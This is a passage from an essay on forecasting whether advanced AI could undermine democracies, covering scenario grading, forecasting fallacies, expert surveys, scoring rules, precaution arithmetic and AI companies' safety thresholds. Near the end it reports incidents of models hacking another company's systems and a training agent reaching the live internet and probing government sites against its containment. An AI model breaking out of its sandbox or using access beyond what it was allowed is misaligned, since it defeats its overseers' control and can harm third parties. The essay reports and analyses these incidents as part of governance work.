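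*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario. It estimates how fast each measure moved relative to the scenario and concludes that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard programming test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
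| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The team got 65% by averaging over categories, because 7 of its 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. Counting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 65% speed, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become 32. The jump from automated programming to superintelligence would then begin around the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team put the jump between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

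The team's predicted dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A change that large in three months shows how much such dates still depend on the latest evidence.

### The story against 2026

In the story, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. This prediction has held up well, since Cotra calculates from METR's assessment of Anthropic that algorithms there are improving two to three times as fast as before. The story looks too fast on long tasks. In a typical run of its timing model, AI completes tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% success by the end of December. As of May, the best figure METR had measured was just over three hours, and it would have to double more than five times in under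 eight months to reach 120. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, which is rapid progress but probably still well short of three weeks.

Politics has gone differently from the story, in which 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026 and a leak causes the great scandal in October 2027. In reality, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic caused widespread alarm thirteen months before the fictional leak, when AI was still much weaker than the story's rogue system. Voters also turned against data centres, a grievance that plays no part in the main story for 2026. The team extended trends in technology fairly well but had no comparable trend for public anger.

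The scenario may also have influenced the events it describes. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it, and the AI Futures Project notes that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. That July, the team had published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of what it thinks should happen. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of safety work. Even in this cautious plan, only 8% of Americans still do paid work by the mid-2030s, so the test claim's condition would very probably be met.

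### Why detail misleads

In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that his team saw value in working events out in detail even if a particular version was unlikely. Readers may mistake that detail for evidence that the scenario will happen.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that professional forecasters can make this error too. They had questioned 115 analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension that year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

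If both figures are right, the second cannot be higher, because every future that contains both the invasion and the suspension also contains the suspension. In symbols, P(A and B) is never greater than P(B). Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine, and they mistook that ease for a higher probability.

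Critics of similar experiments have suggested that people who see both options side by side read the shorter one as "a break *without* an invasion", which would make their answers reasonable. That explanation works poorly here because each analyst saw only one version. But the experiment does not show which estimate was wrong. The analysts who read only about the suspension may have forgotten that a crisis over Poland could cause it. A good scenario can correct such an oversight, as long as the reader then raises the estimate for the outcome, whatever its cause, and keeps the estimate for the detailed story below it.

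Adding details to a story can make it much less likely. If a story has ten details, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has an 11% chance. The reader can ignore details that don't matter to the forecast, such as the exact vote on a committee. The forecast depends on the combined probability of all the different stories that lead to the same outcome.

A reader can break the same rule when judging the test claim. After following the whole argument about machine labour, they may give AI a 30% chance of bringing down an old democracy between 2035 and 2045, but give only a 20% chance to an old democracy falling in that decade for any reason. They then have to change at least one of those numbers.

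### Why long chains mislead too

A forecaster can underestimate how likely an outcome is by splitting it into so many uncertain steps that multiplying their probabilities gives almost zero. In August 2015 the election analyst Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination the following year.

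One unlikely result does not prove that 2% was wrong, but the method had clear weaknesses. A candidate who survives the first three stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fourth should rise. Excess caution at each step also compounds. If a forecaster never gives any step more than 90%, an outcome that is bound to happen gets only 35% when divided into ten steps, and 12% when divided into twenty. A chain also describes only one path, and the outcome may come about by another. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy.

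The number of steps in a scenario is partly the forecaster's choice, so a forecaster can reach almost any probability. Enthusiasts can keep the estimate high by telling one vivid story without counting its steps, and sceptics can lower it by splitting the story into more steps. An assessor can guard against both by making two estimates, one by multiplying the probabilities of the steps and one by starting from the base rate, and looking for the reason if the results differ.

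### Numbers for the test claim

The causal story behind the test claim has four links. The probabilities below are purely illustrative, and each assumes that the earlier links have held:

- AI can do most paid work by 2035: 0.5
- Employers and governments then adopt it widely enough, in time: 0.6
- Those in power in at least one old democracy come to depend much less on citizens: 0.5
- Constitutional checks on them then fail by 2045: 0.1

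The test claim begins with "if", so its probability leaves out the first number, the chance that AI can do the work. If AI can do the work, the chance that the story comes true is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 3%. The chance that all of it happens, including the advance in AI, is half that, or 1.5%. People who argue about the claim often confuse these two figures. A sceptic about AI can accept the 3% without expecting that AI will ever be able to do the work.

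The table changes one input at a time and then all of them together.

| Input | Range tried | Chance if AI can do the work | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.2 to 0.9 | 3% | 0.6% to 2.7% |
| Adoption | 0.3 to 0.9 | 1.5% to 4.5% | 0.75% to 2.25% |
| Reduced dependence | 0.2 to 0.8 | 1.2% to 4.8% | 0.6% to 2.4% |
| Failed checks | 0.02 to 0.4 | 0.6% to 12% | 0.3% to 6% |
| All at once | lowest to highest | 0.1% to 29% | 0.02% to 26% |

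The failure of constitutional checks makes the most difference and is the link with the least evidence, because no democracy has ever been able to manage without its citizens' labour. Most public argument concerns the first link, which does not affect the conditional answer.

The last input, a 0.1 chance that at least one old democracy fails, would imply a risk of about 0.4% per country over the decade if all 25 had reached this point and faced independent risks. That is less than half the ordinary risk of roughly 1% per country per decade used for the base rate. A reader who thinks citizens would be in serious danger if they lost their economic leverage should therefore choose a higher number. A risk of 2% per country would raise the input to 0.4, the top of the range, and the conditional chance to 12%.

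Someone who can't decide between 0.02 and 0.4 should use the average, 0.21, which gives 6.3%. That is more than twice the original answer, because 0.4 raises the estimate more than 0.02 lowers it.

The links may also share causes. Suppose that half of all possible futures have weak institutions, with inputs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.18 after the first link, and half have strong ones, with inputs of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.02. The averages are still 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and multiplying them gives 3%. But the chance is about 10% in the weak half and 0.2% in the strong half, so the overall answer is 5%. Splitting links too finely lowers the answer. If an assessor divides adoption into five steps and gives each a probability of 0.8, adoption falls from 0.6 to 0.33 and the answer falls from 3% to 1.6%, without any new evidence.

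### Other routes and the background rate

The 3% covers one route. A government could also fall to a coup with machine soldiers, a war over superintelligence, emergency powers that never end, or AI that escapes control. Suppose, again only for illustration, that capable AI adds a 3% chance of a successful coup somewhere among the old democracies and 2% for each of the other three routes. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of the five brings down an old democracy is 1 − 0.97² × 0.98³, or about 11%. The total would be lower if the routes overlapped, for instance if a war also provided the excuse for permanent emergency rule.

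An old democracy could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, with a background chance of about 22% for the decade. Adding the slow route alone raises this to about 24%. Adding all five routes raises it to about 31%, which is the probability of the test claim as worded on these numbers, but AI accounts for only 9 percentage points of that.

An assessor could honestly report any of the three figures, because they answer different questions. A newspaper could use the same assessment to report either a 3% chance that AI ends democracy by replacing workers or a 31% chance that a democracy falls in the age of AI. Before accepting either number, a reader needs to know which routes it includes and whether it includes the background rate.

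### Asking a group of experts

An assessor would like to base these inputs on more than one person's judgment. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, collects the judgments of a group. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity keeps the most senior or talkative person from dominating, and the later rounds let people change their minds without embarrassment. The risk is that experts move towards the middle of the group's answers without being persuaded by the reasons.

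A policy Delphi is instead meant to map disagreement about what to do. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports one on European AI governance, run in mid-2024. The researchers invited 203 specialists. Twenty-two people answered the first round and 19 the second, 29 people in all. Most came from universities, think tanks and European institutions, with only two from industry in the first round and one in the second. They rated how likely and how desirable various developments were and explained their answers. The researchers did not show them the first round's results in full, and let new people join the second round, because they wanted a range of views more than a consensus.

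Twelve of the 22 respondents (55%) named the concentration of power in AI companies among the most prominent risks to democratic societies. Disinformation came next with 46%, followed by algorithmic discrimination with 41% and economic disruption with 32%. The concentration of power in the largest American AI companies was also seen by 55% as the most pressing gap in the European Union's approach.

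These figures show what worried one group of specialists, but they are not probabilities. An expert can call a risk prominent while thinking it has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. With only 22 respondents, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way even if they had been randomly selected from European specialists, so specialists as a whole may not rank concentration of power above disinformation. Power could also become concentrated in companies without a government losing its constitution.

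The answers on likelihood are more useful for assessing the route to upheaval in which rapid change overloads governments. Ojanen and colleagues found that 81% of the experts thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. They also found that 86% considered robust global governance of AI by 2030 desirable, but only about a quarter thought it likely, a difference they call a desirability-probability gap. This gap is a good sign, because it suggests that the experts were not simply predicting what they wanted.

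### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, runs a larger and more numerical project. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists, the general public and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Asking the same people repeatedly shows who changes their mind when new evidence arrives.

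The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how AI would rank among past technologies by 2040. The scale puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, while the public's forecast hardly changed.

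The panel defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the two median probabilities gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039.

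That is much lower than the illustrative 0.5 for AI doing most paid work by 2035. The definitions differ, since the panel's standard excludes physical work but requires AI to beat most professionals rather than match an average worker. Still, someone who trusts the panel might lower the probability of ability to 0.1. The overall chance of the causal story would then fall from 1.5% to 0.3%, while the 3% chance conditional on ability would stay the same.

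The panel's recent record is a reason to be careful with its long-range forecasts. When the survey opened, the best model could complete software tasks that take people an hour and a half with 80% success. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The median expert expected models to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030, while superforecasters expected 2028. Models were already finishing many day-long tasks in December 2026, so the experts' date looks too late.

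Forecasts in older surveys have also moved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for human-level AI was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. It raises the question of whether the change reflects real learning or an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The 2023 survey's date was 24 years away, and so was the panel's date of 2050 when it answered in 2026. The match may be a coincidence, but a date that stays equally far off as time passes is a reason for suspicion.

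Wording can also spoil a survey. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report after critics found an error in how it handled a question about the panel's own future views. Predicting how a panel will vote is different from predicting an event, so someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will one day choose "rapid progress" has not given rapid progress a 30% chance.

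### How tournament forecasters did

Predictions whose dates have passed are a better test of accuracy than agreement among experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines a contest the institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

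The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI progress on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

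The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million. So assuming that experts always underestimate change would not correct their forecasts.

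Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, were more accurate than the individual forecasters. They did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or rare events that did not occur. The rules are therefore useful baselines for judging any forecast, but poor guides to rare events such as the fall of a democracy, which a prediction of no change always misses. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than one person's forecast, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

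People's accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-term catastrophe, so knowing who forecast 2025 best doesn't settle the disagreement about 2045. The next large group of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

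Forecasts for shorter periods have also missed in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey whose respondents expected the best score on the same programming test to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached only 81%. They also predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual revenue. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster found by early March that their mid-January prediction about time horizons was clearly too cautious. Another prediction, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, seemed wrong at first, but the result was more ambiguous on inspection.

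### Scoring one forecast, then many

The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far a forecast was from what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning the Olympiad gold medal. AI won it, so they scored (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95. The specialists gave it 8.6% and scored 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25. If AI had failed to win gold, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005.

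Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance, saying 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, where lower is better. Saying zero to sound sober gives 0.30, and saying 50% to avoid commitment gives 0.25.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 2.3% chance do happen about once in 43 times. Over the tournament's four AI questions, the superforecasters averaged 0.82 and the specialists 0.58. The four results share a cause, faster progress in AI than most people expected, so these very poor scores are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. These four results were also the surprising ones, and across all the questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

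A scenario without probabilities cannot be given a Brier score. Kokotajlo's team instead measured the pace of events, which works for revenue and test scores but not for a whistleblower or a coup. To make a political scenario testable, its writers would have to give the probability of each important event happening by a stated date.

Nobody can usefully score the test claim before 2045, and even then it will yield only one yes-or-no result. Assessors can score its early links sooner. They might ask whether AI will match people by 2030 in the tasks that filled a quarter of paid hours in 2025, whether taxes on wages will supply a smaller share of revenue in most old democracies, or whether any of those countries will put armed machines under one official's sole command. Good scores on these questions would not prove that a forecaster is right about constitutions, but repeated bad scores would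 give reason to doubt the larger story.

With enough questions of this kind, scoring reveals excessive scepticism as well as fantasy. If fifteen of fifty startling predictions about AI come true on time, a sceptic who gave each one a 2% chance scores an average of 0.29, and an enthusiast who gave each 98% scores 0.67. Someone who said 30% every time does better than both, scoring 0.21, without knowing which fifteen would come true. If thirty-five had come true instead, the sceptic would have scored 0.67, even if each doubt had sounded reasonable at the time.

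## Deciding what to do before the answer is known

Governments can't wait until 2045 to find out whether the test claim was right. By then they will have bought their military AI, chosen what to tax and decided who may inspect AI companies. They have to make these choices while the chance of harm is still a rough guess.

### Easy to change, hard to foresee

People now call this problem Collingridge's dilemma, after David Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980). To prevent a technology from doing harm, people must know what the harm will be while they can still change the technology, and they seldom do. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes Collingridge: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds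 a political reason: by then, groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed around it.

In the first decade of the twentieth century, a British royal commission on the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Nobody on the commission could have foreseen suburbs where it is hard to live without a car.

But people sometimes know about a danger and still fail to prevent it. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, soon after it went on sale, and companies sold it anyway. The last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. Some dangers of AI are already clear without more research, such as the risk in an army of machines that obeys one person.

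Collingridge doubted that better prediction would solve the problem and preferred decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. By that standard, a five-year contract for military AI is better than a permanent one, even if both look equally safe when they are signed.

### What a precaution is worth

A simple rule compares the cost of a measure with the loss it can be expected to prevent:

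value of a measure = chance of the loss × share of that chance removed × size of the loss

The illustrative numbers for the test claim give the whole causal story, from capable AI to failed constitutional checks, a 1.5% chance. If the resulting loss would equal one year of a country's income, the expected loss is 1.5% of a year's income. The country should then be willing to spend up to 0.75% of a year's income on a measure that halves the chance.

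Any new danger that the measure creates has to come off its value. The table changes one input at a time.

| Case | The measure is worth up to |
|---|---|
| 1.5% chance, loss of 100, chance halved | 0.75 |
| Chance of 0.3% | 0.15 |
| Chance of 6% | 3 |
| Loss of 1,000 | 7.5 |
| The measure has a 0.5% chance of causing the same loss | 0.25 |
| The measure has a 1% chance of causing the same loss | −0.25 |

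The last two rows matter most for strong measures. If a precaution itself had a 0.75% chance of ending constitutional government, it would be worthless even if it were free. Mass surveillance could easily carry a risk of that size, since a later government could use it against the opposition.

The chance of the whole story ran from 0.02% to 26% when all its inputs varied together, so the measure could be worth anything from 0.01 to 13 units. That range is too wide to set a budget. The rule is more useful for finding how high the chance must be to justify the measure. If dividing command of armed machines costs 0.05 units and halves the chance, it is worth doing whenever the chance is above 0.1%. People who disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 10% can still agree that the measure is worth doing. The size of the loss is a political judgement that forecasters cannot make for other people.

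Waiting also has value, because the measure may turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose the measure costs 0.5 units, so acting now gains 0.25 units on average. On the same numbers, a government that waits until AI can do most paid work has an even chance of never having to pay for the measure. If AI does reach that point, the chance of the loss is 3%, so halving it is worth 1.5 units and the net gain is 1 unit. Waiting therefore gains 0.5 units on average, twice as much as acting now.

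This assumes that the measure will cost the same and work as well later, which Collingridge doubted. Acting now is better if the cost more than doubles in the meantime, or if the delayed measure would remove less than a third of the chance instead of half. A parliament can raise unemployment benefits fairly quickly at any time, so it loses little by waiting. Dividing command of machine soldiers is easy before the army buys them, but afterwards it may require the consent of whoever commands them.

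### Tiny chances of vast losses

The rule fails when the chance is tiny and the loss has no obvious limit. Suppose someone describes a way in which AI might end humanity and all its possible descendants, values the loss at 10 billion units and puts the chance at one in a billion. The expected loss is 10 units, more than six times the expected loss from the test claim's causal story. If a critic persuades everyone that the chance is a hundred times smaller, the speaker can describe a loss a hundred times larger, which brings the expected loss back to 10 units.

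Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a huge reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify handing over the wallet.

Some people accept the arithmetic, which means they never have to ignore a possible victim. But policy then depends on the numbers with the least evidence behind them, and anyone can win an argument by imagining a bigger disaster.

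Others ignore chances below some cutoff. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which such men didn't worry about. But people can divide a danger until every part falls below the cutoff. Someone using Buffon's cutoff would ignore each of a hundred unrelated dangers with a one in 20,000 chance, although the chance that at least one happens is about 0.5%.

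Planners can also cap the loss they assign to any outcome. With a cap of a million units, the one-in-a-billion story has an expected loss of 0.001 units. But a disaster at the cap then counts the same as one that kills twice as many people.

A fourth response is to demand more evidence for larger claims. This is the most sensible response in everyday use, and it fits Nordmann's complaint about credulity. But it would have counted against Leo Szilard in 1933, when he had an argument for a nuclear chain reaction but no experiment. When an outcome is very unlikely, it is often unclear whether a measure against it helps. A ban on AI research might prevent an extinction, or it might prevent the discovery that would have averted one. If there is no evidence either way, the two possibilities cancel out, though an assessor can abuse this argument to dismiss any measure they dislike.

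The test claim doesn't need any of these remedies. Households insure against fires that have well under a 1% chance each year, and nobody considers that a case of Pascal's mugging. Anyone who dismisses the test claim as too unlikely to matter has to argue that its chance is thousands of times smaller than 1.5%.

### Measures that do tolerably well in many futures

When nobody trusts the probabilities, planners can look for a policy that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it is the best in none. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed this approach, called robust decision making, and American water agencies have used it to plan for rainfall and demand they could not predict. Planners use a computer model to test several policies, each in hundreds or thousands of futures. They look for the conditions in which a policy fails badly, change the policy to cope with them, and test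 it again.

In the following invented example, each figure is a policy's total cost in units, including any harm the policy fails to prevent.

| Policy | AI stays a manageable tool | Machines replace most workers | One office gets far ahead in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Ban the most advanced AI | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| Divide command and admit auditors | 2 | 15 | 15 |

Planners define a policy's "regret" as the difference between its loss and the lowest loss any policy would have in the same future. Waiting has a regret of 40 if one office gets far ahead, and a ban has a regret of 25 if AI stays manageable. Dividing command and admitting auditors does not have the lowest loss in any future, but its regret is never more than 10.

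The planners can then work out what someone would have to believe to prefer another policy. If the two bad futures are equally likely, waiting is best only for someone at least 93% sure that AI will stay manageable, and a ban is best only for someone who puts that chance below about 25%. The third policy is best for everyone in between, so they can agree on it without first agreeing on how likely AI is to stay manageable.

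The method is weaker for politics than for water because engineers have good models of reservoirs, but nobody has a model that calculates when an army will refuse orders. The answer also depends on which futures the planners include. If someone adds a column for a future in which auditors steal an AI system and destroy a city with it, the third policy may look terrible. The planners need some idea of what is plausible to decide whether that column belongs in the table.

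### Who decides which futures are plausible

Anticipatory governance is an attempt to involve more people in such decisions while a technology is still being developed. Researchers at Arizona State University promoted it for nanotechnology from about 2008. *Responsibility through Anticipation?* (Urueña, 2022) describes four ways of using a picture of the future. People can treat it as a prediction, as a target to reach or avoid, or as one of several alternatives worth exploring. They can also study the picture itself, asking who produced it and what they assumed.

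Supporters of anticipatory governance reject prediction as a basis for governing technology, partly because predictions usually assume that existing political arrangements will continue. Nordmann objected that thinking about the future distracts people from the present and gives them an illusion of control. Urueña replies that the objection applies mainly to prediction. Studying the pictures of the future that companies and governments now use keeps attention on the present, and he thinks other kinds of foresight exercise should include such work.

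Urueña argues that people negotiate which futures count as plausible. Each group judges a future by what it already believes and values, and by how it connects those beliefs. A general and a union official may therefore disagree about whether machine soldiers would ever fire on a crowd, even though neither has made a logical error. They need standards for comparing their reasons, but whoever sets those standards also decides in advance which futures the group will take seriously. One proposed standard is that every acceptable future must respect human rights, but very different societies could meet it.

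Urueña wants discussions of plausibility to remove badly supported stories and to make people state their assumptions and notice who is missing. The European panel on AI governance, for example, consisted of specialists, with hardly anyone from industry. Call-centre workers might have described a different path from automation to political anger.

This procedure is good for listing possible futures but poor for deciding how much weight each one deserves. Urueña admits that it has no mechanism for choosing between conflicting judgements, and a group can easily agree on something very unlikely. His case is also theoretical, and he accepts that researchers would have to observe real exercises to find out whether they work. Forecasts that people can score for accuracy are better for setting the weights, even though anticipatory governance makes little use of them.

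### Thresholds agreed in advance

A warning threshold answers Collingridge's dilemma more directly. People agree on a response while change is still easy and carry it out only if a measurement reaches a stated level.

The level of the threshold determines how many false alarms there will be. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new AI models are dangerous. A threshold based on early signs might stop 9 of them, along with 18 safe models. One that requires clear evidence might stop only 5 dangerous models and 2 safe ones. The early threshold therefore stops 4 more dangerous models, but also 16 more safe ones. It is the better choice if missing a dangerous model does more than four times as much harm as stopping a safe one.

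Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is met if AI doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. The company can declare the threshold met before that happens, and on 10 November it did so based only on expected progress. A day earlier, in the safety report for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think this model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the safety report was about a single model and the declaration was about where research is heading.

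Counting expected progress makes sense because an acceleration takes months to measure, and METR needed eleven weeks to estimate this one. But outsiders can't check what a company expects, so a company that wanted to avoid its threshold could claim to expect less. Anthropic did the opposite shortly before selling shares to the public, which makes its statement more believable.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gives two reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models. One of its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and early tests suggested that a model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September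 after more tests, concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, confirming the preliminary evidence on which the company had acted.

OpenAI's September pause followed the failure of a safeguard. An agent in training reached the live internet, and the company explained, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models. It promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). A few days before the company resumed on 1 October, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any such training run continues.

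In all these cases, the company that built the models decided whether it had crossed a line, what to stop and when to start again. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of this framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, and that OpenAI was rewriting it in August. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) says that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust meant to protect the company's public mission. The American government did not take over these decisions. Condon quotes President Trump as saying, after the September pause, that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

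Caution has taken the companies time and computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports another delay at the end of November. But a company that stops alone may fall behind one that doesn't, so both now want common rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes a law with independent testing, evaluators inside the companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself, though he still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

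OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Like Anthropic's pretraining loss, this score can miss what a model learns in later training.

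Outside evidence is improving. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations, including METR, that the company is letting in to examine its models and safeguards. Their findings could help regulators as well as the company. But thresholds for hacking and research speed do not cover who commands the machines or whether a government obeys its courts, so anyone worried about the test claim needs other measurements.

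### A watch list for the test claim

A national statistics office or parliamentary auditor could publish the figures below, since neither sells AI nor commands an army. The warning levels are illustrative. A parliament would have to agree on the levels and the responses before any figure came close to its warning level.

| Link | Indicator | Warning level | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
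| AI can do the work | Share of 2025's paid hours spent on tasks that AI now does as well and as cheaply as people | A quarter by 2030 | Adopt the measures that would cost much more later |
| Employers and governments adopt it | Hours people work in occupations where AI has matched them at lower cost for two years | Down by a fifth in most of these occupations | Provide incomes that do not depend on having a job |
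| Rulers depend less on citizens | Share of government revenue from taxes on wages and household spending | Down five percentage points in five years, with tax rates unchanged | Give citizens a protected share in the new sources of revenue |
| Constitutional checks fail | Final court rulings that the government openly disobeys | One | Withhold money for armed machines until the government complies |
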